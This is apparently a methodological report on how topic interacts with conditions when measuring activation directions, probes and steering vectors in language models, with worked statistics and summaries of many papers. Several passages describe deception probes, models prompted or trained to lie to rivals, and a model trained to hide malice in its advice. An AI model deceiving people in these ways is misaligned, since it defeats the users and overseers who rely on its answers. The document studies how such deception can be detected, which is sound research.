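Topic doesn't bias any of the three results, because every prompt is paired with another on the same topic. The results differ because each averages over a different mix of topics. The second researcher, who reports only the average, would conclude that urgency has no effect, even though it has one within every topic. A study therefore has to specify its topics and their weights as part of its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. An average that counts every topic equally can differ from one that weights topics by how often users ask about them, and both can be correct.

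Real activations contain reversals of this kind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes early-layer probes that labelled negated statements backwards, and traces the error to two directions. True affirmative statements and true statements containing "not" lie at opposite ends of the first, reversing direction, but at the same end of the second, stable one. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and deeper in the model the stable direction dominates. A researcher who averaged the effect of truth over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements at layer 7 would cancel the reversing direction, the larger of the two at that layer.

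### The range for a new topic

In the eight-topic example, the average effect of urgency was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. That interval is about the average. For the effect a researcher would measure on a ninth topic, with the same number of prompts, the range is wider:

mean ± t × (standard deviation of the differences) × √(1 + 1/T)

With T = 8 topics, this gives 0.56 ± 2.36 × 0.393 × 1.06, or −0.42 to 1.55. The calculation assumes that the effects are roughly normal and that the ninth topic comes from the same kind of list as the other eight. The average effect is clearly positive, but the effect on the next topic could easily be zero or negative. Adding topics keeps narrowing the confidence interval for the average, but the range for a new topic never gets much narrower than two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

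Some of this range is noise in measuring the new topic. With 20 prompts per condition and noise of variance 1, each topic-level difference contains noise of variance 2/20 = 0.10. The eight differences have a variance of 0.154, which leaves 0.154 − 0.10 = 0.054 as the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.23. The 95% range for the true effect on a new topic is then:

0.56 ± 2.36 × √(0.054 + 0.154/8), or −0.08 to 1.20

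Eight topics are too few to estimate τ well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.73. A τ of 0 would mean that urgency has the same effect on every topic, while a τ of 0.73 would mean that its effect is negative on about a fifth of all topics.

### Why each topic needs more than one pair

If a study has only one pair per topic, the differences have variance τ² + 2σ², and no calculation can divide that sum into its two parts. A variance of 2.1 could come from noise of variance 1 in each score plus a small interaction of 0.1, or from a large interaction and no noise at all. A second pair on each topic solves the problem. Pairs on the same topic share γₜ, so any difference between them must be noise. The calculation has three steps:

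1. Compute the variance of the pair differences inside each topic, and average it over topics.
2. Divide by the number of pairs per topic. This is the noise in one topic-level difference.
3. Subtract it from the variance of the topic-level differences. The remainder estimates τ², and a negative remainder counts as zero.

This works only if the researcher writes each pair on a topic separately. Pairs made from one template also share their wording, and the calculation would attribute the effect of that wording to the topic.

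Repeated trials can also show whether an effect differs between individual questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy, using 20 attempts at each question with the added text and 20 without. It then splits the attempts into two halves, measures each question's change in accuracy in each half, and correlates the two sets of changes across questions. If the changes were only noise, the correlation would be close to zero. It averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and between 0.50 and 0.62 on three other benchmarks. The added text therefore reliably affected some questions more than others, which an overall accuracy score can hide. The affected questions differed between models. Noise could not explain this difference, because the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two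 models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

A study should report the effect on every topic with its standard error, and τ with its interval. In the eight-topic example, each topic's effect has a standard error of √0.10 = 0.32, so the −0.1 for gardening is no evidence that urgency has a negative effect there. The study should also report the mean effect with each topic left out in turn. These estimates show whether a single topic accounts for the result, but they can miss a wide spread across many topics, so they are no substitute for τ. Gardening's effect is 0.66 below the mean, yet dropping it raises the mean by only 0.09, because the mean also depends on the other seven topics.

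### A difference vector for every topic

The same question arises for whole activations. Each topic has its own difference vector, the mean urgent activation minus the mean routine one, and the usual difference-in-means direction is the average of these vectors. Suppose that there are T of them, all of length one, and that any two have the same cosine c. The cosine between each vector and their average is then:

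√([1 + (T − 1)c] / T)

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the design effect. For eight topics it gives:

| Cosine between any two topics | Cosine between a topic and the average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.35 |

In the last row, urgency moves each topic's activations in a different direction, and the average direction matches none of them. The projections of these topics onto the average don't reveal this, because every topic shows the same positive effect of 0.35 and the sign-flip test gives its smallest possible p-value. But a ninth topic whose direction is perpendicular to the other eight would show no effect along the average, so testing on held-out topics would expose the problem.

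Two topics can also share a direction but differ in how far urgency moves their activations. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the researcher has to compare lengths separately, after allowing for noise. With 4,096 independent components, noise of variance 1 and 20 prompts per condition, noise adds about 410 to the expected squared length of a difference vector. A topic with no effect would then have a measured length of about 20.2, and a topic with a true effect of length 10 would measure about 22.6. Subtracting 410 from each squared length approximately recovers the true lengths of 0 and 10.

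### Judging a cosine against its ceiling

Noise lowers cosines as well. If urgency has exactly the same effect on two topics, a vector of length L, the expected dot product of their measured difference vectors is L². Each measured vector is longer than L because of its noise. With d components and m prompts per condition, the result is roughly:

expected cosine = L² / (L² + 2dσ²/m)

With the numbers above and L = 10, this is 100 / 510, or 0.20. A researcher who compared that with 1 would conclude that the two topics have little in common, although their true effects are identical.

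Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested this kind of formula on a small Qwen model with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Directions from two random halves of the data had cosines from 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer, and the formula predicted them to within 0.001. These cosines are high because the set is large and the contrast is strong. For the same contrast, the formula gives 0.78 to 0.92 with 20 prompts per condition and 0.41 to 0.71 with four. Closely matched prompts probably differ less than harmful and harmless ones, which would lower these values further.

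The data can supply the right standard of comparison:

1. Inside each topic, divide the pairs at random into two halves, compute a difference vector from each half, and take their cosine. Average this over many random divisions and call the result r.
2. Correct for the smaller size of the halves with the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives 2r / (1 + r) as the reliability of the topic's full vector.
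3. For topics A and B, multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root. This is the ceiling, the cosine to expect if both topics have the same true direction.
4. Compare the measured cosine between A and B with the ceiling instead of with 1.

In the example, halves with 10 prompts per condition would have a cosine of 0.11, which the formula corrects to 0.20. That matches the expected cosine between two topics with identical effects.

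*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the same ceiling for comparisons between models. If one measurement has a reliability of 0.80 and another 0.90, their expected agreement is at most 0.85. The paper also divides the observed agreement by the ceiling, but always prints the raw value next to the result, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. A corrected value above 1 means that the assumptions behind the formula have failed, most likely because the two measurements share some of their errors. This can happen, for example, when both topics use the same sentence templates.

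Two directions can also have a high cosine and still differ by more than noise. Varshney compared the direction for harmful prompts in the original model with the one in a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, and found a cosine of 0.965. Within the compressed copy, directions computed from random halves of the data had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, so noise was too small to explain the lower cosine between the two models. Varshney says the noise must be measured inside the compressed copy because compression could have made the activations noisier. Topics may also differ in noise, so each needs its own reliability estimate.

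*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) supplements the split-half ceiling with a test on held-out patients. The paper subtracts one contrast direction from another and projects these patients onto the difference. If the two directions differ only by noise, the projection should sort the patients no better than chance. The same test would work for the directions of two topics.

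Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied split halves to sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. For each language, they used 25 topics with four pairs each, and each pair had a pleased message and an annoyed one. They chose a layer using ten topics. They then repeatedly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, keeping each topic's pairs together, and compared the directions from the two groups. Across four models, the cosines between these directions at the last token were 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

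Low agreement in this test can come from noise or from real differences between topics. A second kind of split, with two of each topic's pairs in each half, would separate these causes. Both halves would then contain the same topics, so only noise could lower the cosine, and the difference in cosine between the two kinds of split would measure how much the effect varies by topic. In this dataset, that difference would also include differences between writers, because the three writers for each language covered different topics.

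Agreement between topics was not a reliable guide to accuracy. In one model, the Yoruba directions from different topics had a cosine of only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer correctly classified the sentiment of new messages 62.5% of the time. High agreement can also be misleading. In another model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the Yoruba directions from different topics agreed at 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to the one that separates long sentences from short ones, with a cosine of 0.997.

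### How the scale creates or hides an interaction

The score equation adds the condition's effect to the topic baseline, so whether γₜ is zero can depend on the scale the researcher uses for the scores.

Most transformers divide the activation by its overall size before each attention and feed-forward calculation. Suppose that a medical activation has length 10 and a baking activation has length 5, and that urgency adds a perpendicular part of length 1 to both. In the raw activations, the effect of urgency is the same on both topics. After scaling to length one, it is about 0.10 for medicine and 0.20 for baking, so scaling has created an interaction between urgency and topic. Scaling can also remove an interaction, if the raw effect grows in proportion to the length of the activation. The model's next calculation uses the normalised activations, which is a reason to prefer them when studying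 what the model could use. Researchers should report which version the scores come from.

Scores with an upper and lower limit cause the same problem. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum, the log-odds, and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

| Topic | Log-odds, routine to urgent | Change | Probability, routine to urgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.23 |
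| Travel | 4 to 5 | 1.0 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Baking | −2 to −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.23 |

Urgency has the same effect on medicine and travel when measured in log-odds, but it seems to have almost no effect on travel when measured in probabilities. Its effect on medicine and baking looks identical in probabilities, although their log-odds change by different amounts. A reversal of sign between topics is more robust to the choice of scale, because a change of scale that keeps all scores in the same order can't turn a consistent rise into a fall.

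AUROC also has limits, since it ignores any shift that affects all scores equally. Varshney simulated two ways a probe can deteriorate. Shifting every score left the AUROC unchanged, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss from a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold then recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy. Varshney had compressed models in mind, but a new topic can cause either failure. A different baseline αₜ shifts the scores, and a negative γₜ weakens the effect. When a probe does badly on a new topic, comparing the AUROC within that topic with the accuracy at the old threshold shows which failure occurred.

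### Truth directions across subjects and tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a 2025 paper from Apple, presents the strongest recent case against a single truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes for the three general-knowledge sets worked on each other's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six separate probes could match the seventh set's own probe either.

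Calling these directions orthogonal overstates how different they are. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so directions with a cosine of 0.3 still have a good deal in common. Azizian and colleagues also compare the cosines with 1 rather than with a split-half ceiling. This matters because logistic regression weights are noisy. Said and colleagues found them less stable than difference-in-means directions in all 23 combinations of model, language and method they could compare. The failures of transfer are better evidence because they don't depend on the cosines, but the question sets differ in length, format and required reasoning as well as in subject.

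The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* transferred well between five kinds of statement, from definitions to ethics, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a set in which the user had asked for falsehoods. Training on all the data together removed this weakness.

That last result fits the findings from Apple better than one would expect from the two titles. Azizian and colleagues also found that a single probe trained on all seven sets worked almost as well as a separate probe for each, and that adding up the seven separate probes did about as well. A successful joint probe can therefore be a sum of directions that each work on one task, like the average of eight perpendicular vectors. The transfer between the five kinds of statement is harder to explain this way, because a probe trained on one kind has no data from which to learn the others' directions.

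*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also proposes a better measure of similarity than the ordinary cosine. It weights the dot product of two probes by the covariance of the test activations, so that directions in which the activations hardly vary count for little:

similarity = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa) × (b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity predicted the AUROC of one dataset's probe on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test prompts, and probes that score prompts similarly also separate them similarly. This helps when comparing topics because noise in the thousands of directions along which activations barely vary no longer hides the agreement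 between probes.

Changing only the subject matter seems to affect truth directions less than changing the kind of task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which cities are in which countries. A probe trained on those city statements failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, where a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82. Instructions also mattered, since putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities produced probe directions almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. The harder statements are also longer, which might explain part of the failure on lists.

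Separately trained probes can also give different results when a single direction would work for every condition. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and give a rival the wrong one. He varied the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, trained a new probe for each version on the conversations with allies, and tested it on those with rivals. The AUROC of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under one reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 versions. The activations therefore still had a direction that worked under every prompt, and the low scores don't show that some prompts reversed the representation of truth. The new probes had learned other directions that fitted their training data equally well. For the version with the largest gap,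 both the new probe and the unchanged one were perfect on further conversations with allies.

Jayabahu trained a Gemma model to lie to rivals but not to allies. The true bit and the answer the model should give are therefore always the same for allies and opposite for rivals, so a probe trained on allies alone could learn either one. That probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while a probe trained on both groups had 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the second probe may detect little more than a copy of the input. The experiment still rules out the common inference that a direction must be missing if a probe from another context fails to find it.

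### Steering vectors across topics

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes, so it can test whether a direction has the same effect on different data. Directions that represent a type of task or a language transfer well. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for transcribing speech from one collection of recordings and applies it to another, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Adding a random vector of the same length to a prompted model made its transcriptions worse than the prompt alone, so the gain from steering didn't come from merely disturbing the activations. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors from a logical inference task raised accuracy on multilingual mathematics problems from 73.6% to 77.0%, compared with 76.5% for vectors from the mathematics problems themselves.

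Steering vectors for style and conduct transfer less dependably. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares how strongly each trait appears in the task its vector came from with how strongly it appears in summaries and emails. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models tested, while tweet style became much stronger than in the original task. The paper suggests that the vectors contain parts specific to the original task.

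An average can also hide opposite effects on single prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from every type of training prompt moved the average answer the intended way, but 29–43% of test samples moved the other way. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half of the samples did. Each sample was measured only once, so noise can't be separated from interaction, but the large differences between behaviours suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation.

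The difference vectors can help predict whether an effect will vary by topic. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the difference vectors of individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before steering. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found a similar pattern across four scientific topics. Using one topic's steering directions on another produced a larger gain when the two topics' directions were more alike. This evidence is thin because it covers only six pairs of topics.

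However, similar directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar effects. Braun also found that seven types of training prompt gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and that these steered about equally well. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on others without being aligned with their vectors. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no consistent effect. Researchers therefore have to test steering on a new topic to know whether it works there.

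### Deception probes and the 70.6%

The study of deception probes from the beginning of this report, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, contains a result that seems to make topic unimportant. It trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, layers, sets of factual statements and choices of tokens, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
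|---|---|---|
| System prompts (honest and dishonest) | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The paper concludes that such probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The small share for the training statements is plausible, because the model reads every statement under both instructions, so the topic baselines cancel. But the result is weak evidence about subject matter, because the 11 sets of statements added for this analysis differ mainly in logical form, such as comparisons, conditionals and negations, and one of them contains no facts.

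Shares of variance also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each factor. The system prompts ranged from "always tell lies" to control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or role-play. Some prompts were bound to make poor deception probes, which raises the prompts' share of the variance and lowers all the others. Using a few similar prompts and training on statements about medicine, law and sport could have given a very different split.

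The analysis of variance covers the training data, and the interaction appears when the test data change. A probe with the standard prompts had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The best prompts also differed from set to set. On questions where the model was under pressure to deny something it knew, prompts about giving the convenient answer raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On the set where the standard probe had 0.984, the best alternative gained only 0.001, partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

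Choosing the best prompts for each set raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. The 0.797 overestimates performance on new data because the researchers chose the prompts using the test results. To check how much of the pattern was real, they chose the best of 16 probes on one half of each set and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In a second check, with artificial data for 16 types of deception, the probe designed for each type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases.

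The effect of deception on a probe's score varies between test sets, but these sets differ in the type of lie, the setting and the pressure on the model as well as in subject. Poor transfer between them also doesn't prove that they share no direction. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe, for example, improved on other datasets after losing most of its components. To measure how much of the variation comes from subject matter, an experiment would need to combine every subject with every type of deception and include several separately written pairs for each combination.

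## When the effect is part of the topic

A researcher can write an urgent and a routine message about dentistry, but not two questions about the same subject of which only one has a sensitive subject. For some conditions, then, no within-topic pair exists. For others a pair exists, but comparing its two members removes part of the effect. Whether to control for topic depends on how topic and condition are related:

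| Role of topic | Example | What a within-topic comparison does | What the study can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | The researcher happened to collect urgent messages mostly about medicine | Removes the bias | The effect of urgency on a given topic, averaged over the chosen topics |
| Route | An instruction to sound anxious leads a model to write about illness | Removes the part of the effect that comes from the change of subject | The total effect of the instruction, or its effect with the subject fixed |
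| Definition | A question counts as sensitive because of its subject | Returns zero | The difference between two named sets of topics |

### Over-matching

Suppose a researcher tells a model to write stories as either an anxious or a calm narrator, then scores the activations on those stories. The anxious narrator writes about illness in 70% of the stories and cooking in 30%, and the calm narrator does the reverse. Stories about illness have a baseline score of 2.0, and stories about cooking have a baseline of 0. Anxiety adds 0.5 to the score on either subject.

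- mean score, anxious = 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.9
- mean score, calm = 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6
- difference = 1.3

Within each topic the difference is 0.5, and the other 0.8 comes from the choice of topic. The same shares and baselines produced a false difference of 0.8 in the earlier example of urgent and routine prompts, where urgency had no effect and the researcher's selection of prompts caused the imbalance. In this example the instruction caused the imbalance, so the 0.8 is a real effect of the instruction. The scores look the same in both cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by knowing how the texts were produced.

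The instruction changes the score by 1.3 when the model chooses its own subject (the total effect) and by 0.5 when the subject is held fixed. Both are legitimate estimands. Epidemiologists call it over-matching when a control removes part of the effect under study. A researcher who wants the total effect but compares only stories on the same subject makes this mistake.

Sorting finished stories by subject can also bias the estimate of the 0.5 effect. If the most anxious stories turn to illness, the anxious stories about cooking are the milder ones, so comparing them with calm stories about cooking understates the effect. Assigning the subject before the model writes, as in the crossed design for emotion stories, avoids this selection, although the events in a story can still vary with the emotion.

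### Why subtraction returns zero

If topic defines the condition, x has the same value for every prompt on a topic. Writing xₜ for that value, the score equation gives:

score = μ + αₜ + xₜ(δ + γₜ) + noise

topic mean = μ + αₜ + xₜ(δ + γₜ) + average noise

score − topic mean = noise − average noise

The effect δ has disappeared, and it would disappear whatever its size. The regression with a constant for each topic can't recover it either. Finding no effect after such a correction therefore provides no evidence about whether the model represents the property.

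Leaving out the correction doesn't isolate δ either. For any number c, one can add c to δ and subtract c × xₜ from each baseline without changing any score. If sensitive topics score 3 points higher than the others, δ could be 3 with equal average baselines, or 0 with baselines that are 3 points higher for other reasons. One can still estimate the difference between the average sensitive topic and the average comparison topic, but it includes everything else that sets the two groups apart. The estimand therefore depends on the choice of comparison topics. A distressing diagnosis differs from parking in being medical as well as in being sensitive, so comparing it with a routine blood test, which is also medical, leaves far fewer other differences in the estimate.

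Such a study also needs many topics, because the topics' baselines no longer cancel. With six topics in each group and baselines with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between group means is √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.58, even with unlimited prompts. The group means would have to differ by about 1.3 to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test.

### Topic sensitivity in patients' queries

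Besides their two scales of urgency, Řeháček and colleagues graded how sensitive each query's subject was. Grade 0 covers administrative questions, whatever illness they mention. Grade 1 covers illness and treatment without a lasting emotional burden, such as the meaning of a test result. Grade 2 covers subjects such as prognosis, fertility, the end of life and the loss of a body part. Tone doesn't count, so a question about losing a leg is grade 2 even if the patient expresses no distress.

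Most of the pairs for medical urgency came from rewriting a query at a higher grade. That method doesn't work here, because raising a query's grade changes its subject. None of the 553 grade-2 queries used for the direction had a partner. For 82% of them, the researchers subtracted the average of all grade-0 queries, and for the rest they subtracted the average of the grade-0 queries in the same cluster.

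| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-2 queries with their own partner | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| Share of the variance in projections explained by topic | 12% | 22% | 81% |
| Agreement with oncologists (weighted kappa) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Effect of changing the grade, relative to a paraphrase | 3.7 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Sensitivity varies mostly between subjects, so even a perfect measure of it would too. The 81% between-subject share is therefore only weak evidence that the direction fails. The same figure for urgency would be a warning, because any subject can come up in an urgent or a calm query. The low agreement with the oncologists is stronger evidence of failure. The researchers think the direction separates clinical text from administrative text, which is the easy boundary between grades 0 and 1, but misses the emotional weight that separates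 grade 2 from grade 1.

They attribute the failure to how the pairs were built and don't conclude that no direction for sensitivity exists. This is right, because the subtraction never isolated sensitivity. They are less cautious about another result. A linear classifier trained on the graded queries reached a kappa of 0.58, and a small neural network did no better, which they take as a hint that sensitivity has no single direction. But these queries had no topic-matched partners either, so both classifiers could have relied on the same difference between clinical and administrative text.

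The queries contain enough information for the task, since three language models that read the text and the grading rules reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.84. Telling an embedding model what to look for made the sensitivity probe worse, although it had helped with medical urgency. With Google's embedding model, for example, the kappa fell from 0.49 under a general instruction to 0.26 under one that described the scale. Řeháček and colleagues suggest that the specific instruction suppresses the topic signal this probe depends on.

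The two oncologists at first disagreed about the sensitivity of 101 of the 200 queries they graded, and 100 of these disagreements were about whether a physical emergency makes a subject highly sensitive. The team decided that it doesn't and regraded the queries. When topic defines a property, a decision like this moves whole topics from one group to the other, which changes the direction.

### Politically sensitive questions

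Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied questions the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. The main set has 24 such questions in six categories: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Each question has a control that asks for the same kind of facts about a subject unconnected with the Party. Frank trained linear probes on the last-token activations of nine open models to tell the sensitive questions from the controls.

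Frank shows that every probe's perfect accuracy on the 48 training prompts is uninformative. Probes trained to distinguish food from technology were also perfect on their training prompts, as were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because there were far fewer prompts than dimensions. Under cross-validation, the accuracy of the shuffled-label probes fell to about 50%.

The more demanding test trained a probe on five categories and tested it on the sixth, for each category in turn. At the best layer, the average accuracy over categories was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested. The folds were very small, which limits what any one of them can show:

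| Prompts in the fold | Chance that guessing gets all of them right | Lower end of the 95% interval after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 79% |

Frank gives the fold sizes as two to eight prompts, but these add up to 24 instead of 48, and a fold of eight can't produce the reported accuracies of 94% and 81%. Doubling every fold gives the right total and matches both scores, as 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16. The true sizes were therefore probably four to 16. Even so, the perfect scores for Hong Kong and COVID would be based on only four prompts each.

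With the doubled sizes, no model made more than four errors in 48 prompts, which is far better than guessing. The differences between models are less certain. GLM-4 scored 94.8%, and GLM-Z1, a related model with extra reasoning training, scored 100%. Frank concludes that this training sharpened the representation, but the gap comes from four prompts. Frank also chose the best layer using the same scores. When scores were averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers, GLM-4 fell to 78.8% and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 99.0% to 83.3%, while the other six models stayed within six points of their best.

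Frank's tests of models' answers show that results from eight prompts can be far off. In a first screen with eight questions, the model Kimi K2 censored Chinese political questions 88 percentage points more often than comparable Western ones. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points. Another model's gap went from −50 to +74 points.

The main problem, which more prompts would not solve, is that every sensitive question concerns Chinese politics and every control concerns something else. A probe that detects Chinese politics would pass all six tests, since holding out Tibet leaves other questions about Chinese politics in the training data. Frank concludes that the models represent political sensitivity in general. The held-out tests rule out chance and cues peculiar to one category, but they can't separate sensitivity from the subject that all six categories share. A food probe trained on bread,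 fruit and cheese would probably recognise soup as well, but Frank tried the food probe only on its training prompts.

Two of Frank's other findings fit either reading. The probes also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, a model that refused none of the political questions in English. Frank describes this as detection without a policy of censorship, but the same result would also be expected if the probes detected the subject. Frank then removed the direction from the activations of four models while they answered. Qwen3-8B named the wrong event in 39% of answers, for example Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in a further 20%. Frank infers that the direction in this model also carries knowledge of the events, which means that it contains topic information. The other three models named no wrong events, so their directions may contain less of this information.

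### What a model prefers

A preference can depend on topic without topic defining it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report posted online for comment, offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to carry out. Choices among 10,000 tasks, with about 15 comparisons for each, gave every task a utility u such that:

P(choose A over B) = Φ(u_A − u_B)

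Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. Gemma's utilities were high for mathematics and fiction and low for harmful requests. A linear probe predicted each task's utility from the activation on that task alone. Its predictions had a correlation with the utilities of 0.86 on new tasks and 0.82 on topics held out of training.

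Because topic influences preference, a probe could predict utility by detecting mathematics, without detecting any representation of liking. Centring each topic would prevent this, but it would also remove any general liking for mathematics that the model does represent. Neither the raw nor the centred correlation is therefore enough to show whether the probe detects topic or liking.

The report tried to answer this with baselines. On held-out topics, embeddings from a small text encoder predicted the preferences with a correlation of 0.35, and activations from Gemma before its chat training did so with 0.63. A reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was too weak a baseline and suggested one with 8 billion. The author agreed, ran it, and replied that it nearly matched the untuned Gemma. Both remained below the chat model, which reached 0.82. The author conceded that this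 gap may arise simply because chat training teaches a model to gather information at the marker that opens its reply, which is where the chat model's probe took its activations.

The later paper from the same project, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used the larger encoder as a text-only baseline, and its probe beat that baseline. The paper doesn't treat the encoder as a pure measure of topic, because fitting it to the same utilities could make it capture some evaluation as well as topic.

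The stronger design leaves the task alone and changes the preference. An instruction such as "You hate cheese" comes before a task about cheese, and the researcher subtracts the probe's score without the instruction from its score with it. Everything that depends only on the task's text cancels, including its topic baseline. The project used several versions of this design:

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
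|---|---|---|
| An instruction to love or hate a subject | A task about that subject | Changes in score and in choices correlate at 0.95 |
| The same instructions | A task of another type, such as a mathematics problem about cheese | Correlation of 0.86 |
| Love of cheese and boredom with mathematics, or the reverse | Tasks that involve either | Correlation of 0.88 |
| One sentence in a ten-sentence biography | The other nine sentences and 50 tasks | The probe ranks the target task first in 36 of 40 comparisons |
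| The model's weights, through further training | The whole prompt | The probe predicts all 11 characters better than the original model's utilities do |

The first three correlations cover only the tasks that the instruction targets. Over all tasks, the first falls to 0.65. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the third result, because both instructions name cheese and mathematics and differ in which one the model is told to love. The biographies are a similar test, since one sentence expresses interest in the target and the other expresses dislike of it.

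A probe could still pass these tests by detecting that the text describes a subject as liked. Gemma has no separate system prompt, so the instruction and the task sit in one message, and only the task part is constant. The paper acknowledges that its tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

To check this, the paper ran the text encoder on the same conversations as the probe. These covered 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, and in each conversation Gemma's reply began to carry out the task. With no persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When an instruction made Gemma play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 higher. The encoder's harmful-minus-harmless difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

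The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe took its activations from the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in the larger Qwen model, the difference shrank but did not change sign. An instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's scores on true and false statements, so text alone can sometimes produce a reversal.

Changing the weights is the cleanest test, because every character then gets the same prompt and a text encoder would produce the same scores for all of them. The paper used versions of Llama 3.1 8B that others had trained to have traits such as sarcasm or lovingness. One had been trained to hide malice in its advice, and its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's. The original model's probe still predicted them with a correlation of 0.25, although the paper chose the best layer separately for each character, which favours the probe.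 However, the probes didn't transfer in either direction between the default Qwen model and a version trained to be sadistic.

### Finer topics, manipulation and separate reporting

When topic defines the property, researchers can sometimes still find a usable pair of prompts by describing the subject more finely. Sensitivity differs between aspects of one illness, so a researcher could keep the illness fixed and compare "Where do I book my breast surgery?" with "Will I lose my breast?". The grading scale of Řeháček and colleagues allows such pairs, because grade 0 covers administrative questions about any illness. About 100 of their 553 grade-2 queries had grade-0 queries in the same cluster, and a direction computed from these matched queries alone would show whether matching helps. For Frank's question, "How large is Tiananmen Square?" could be the control for "What happened in Tiananmen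 Square in 1989?", because a probe that detects only China would score the two alike.

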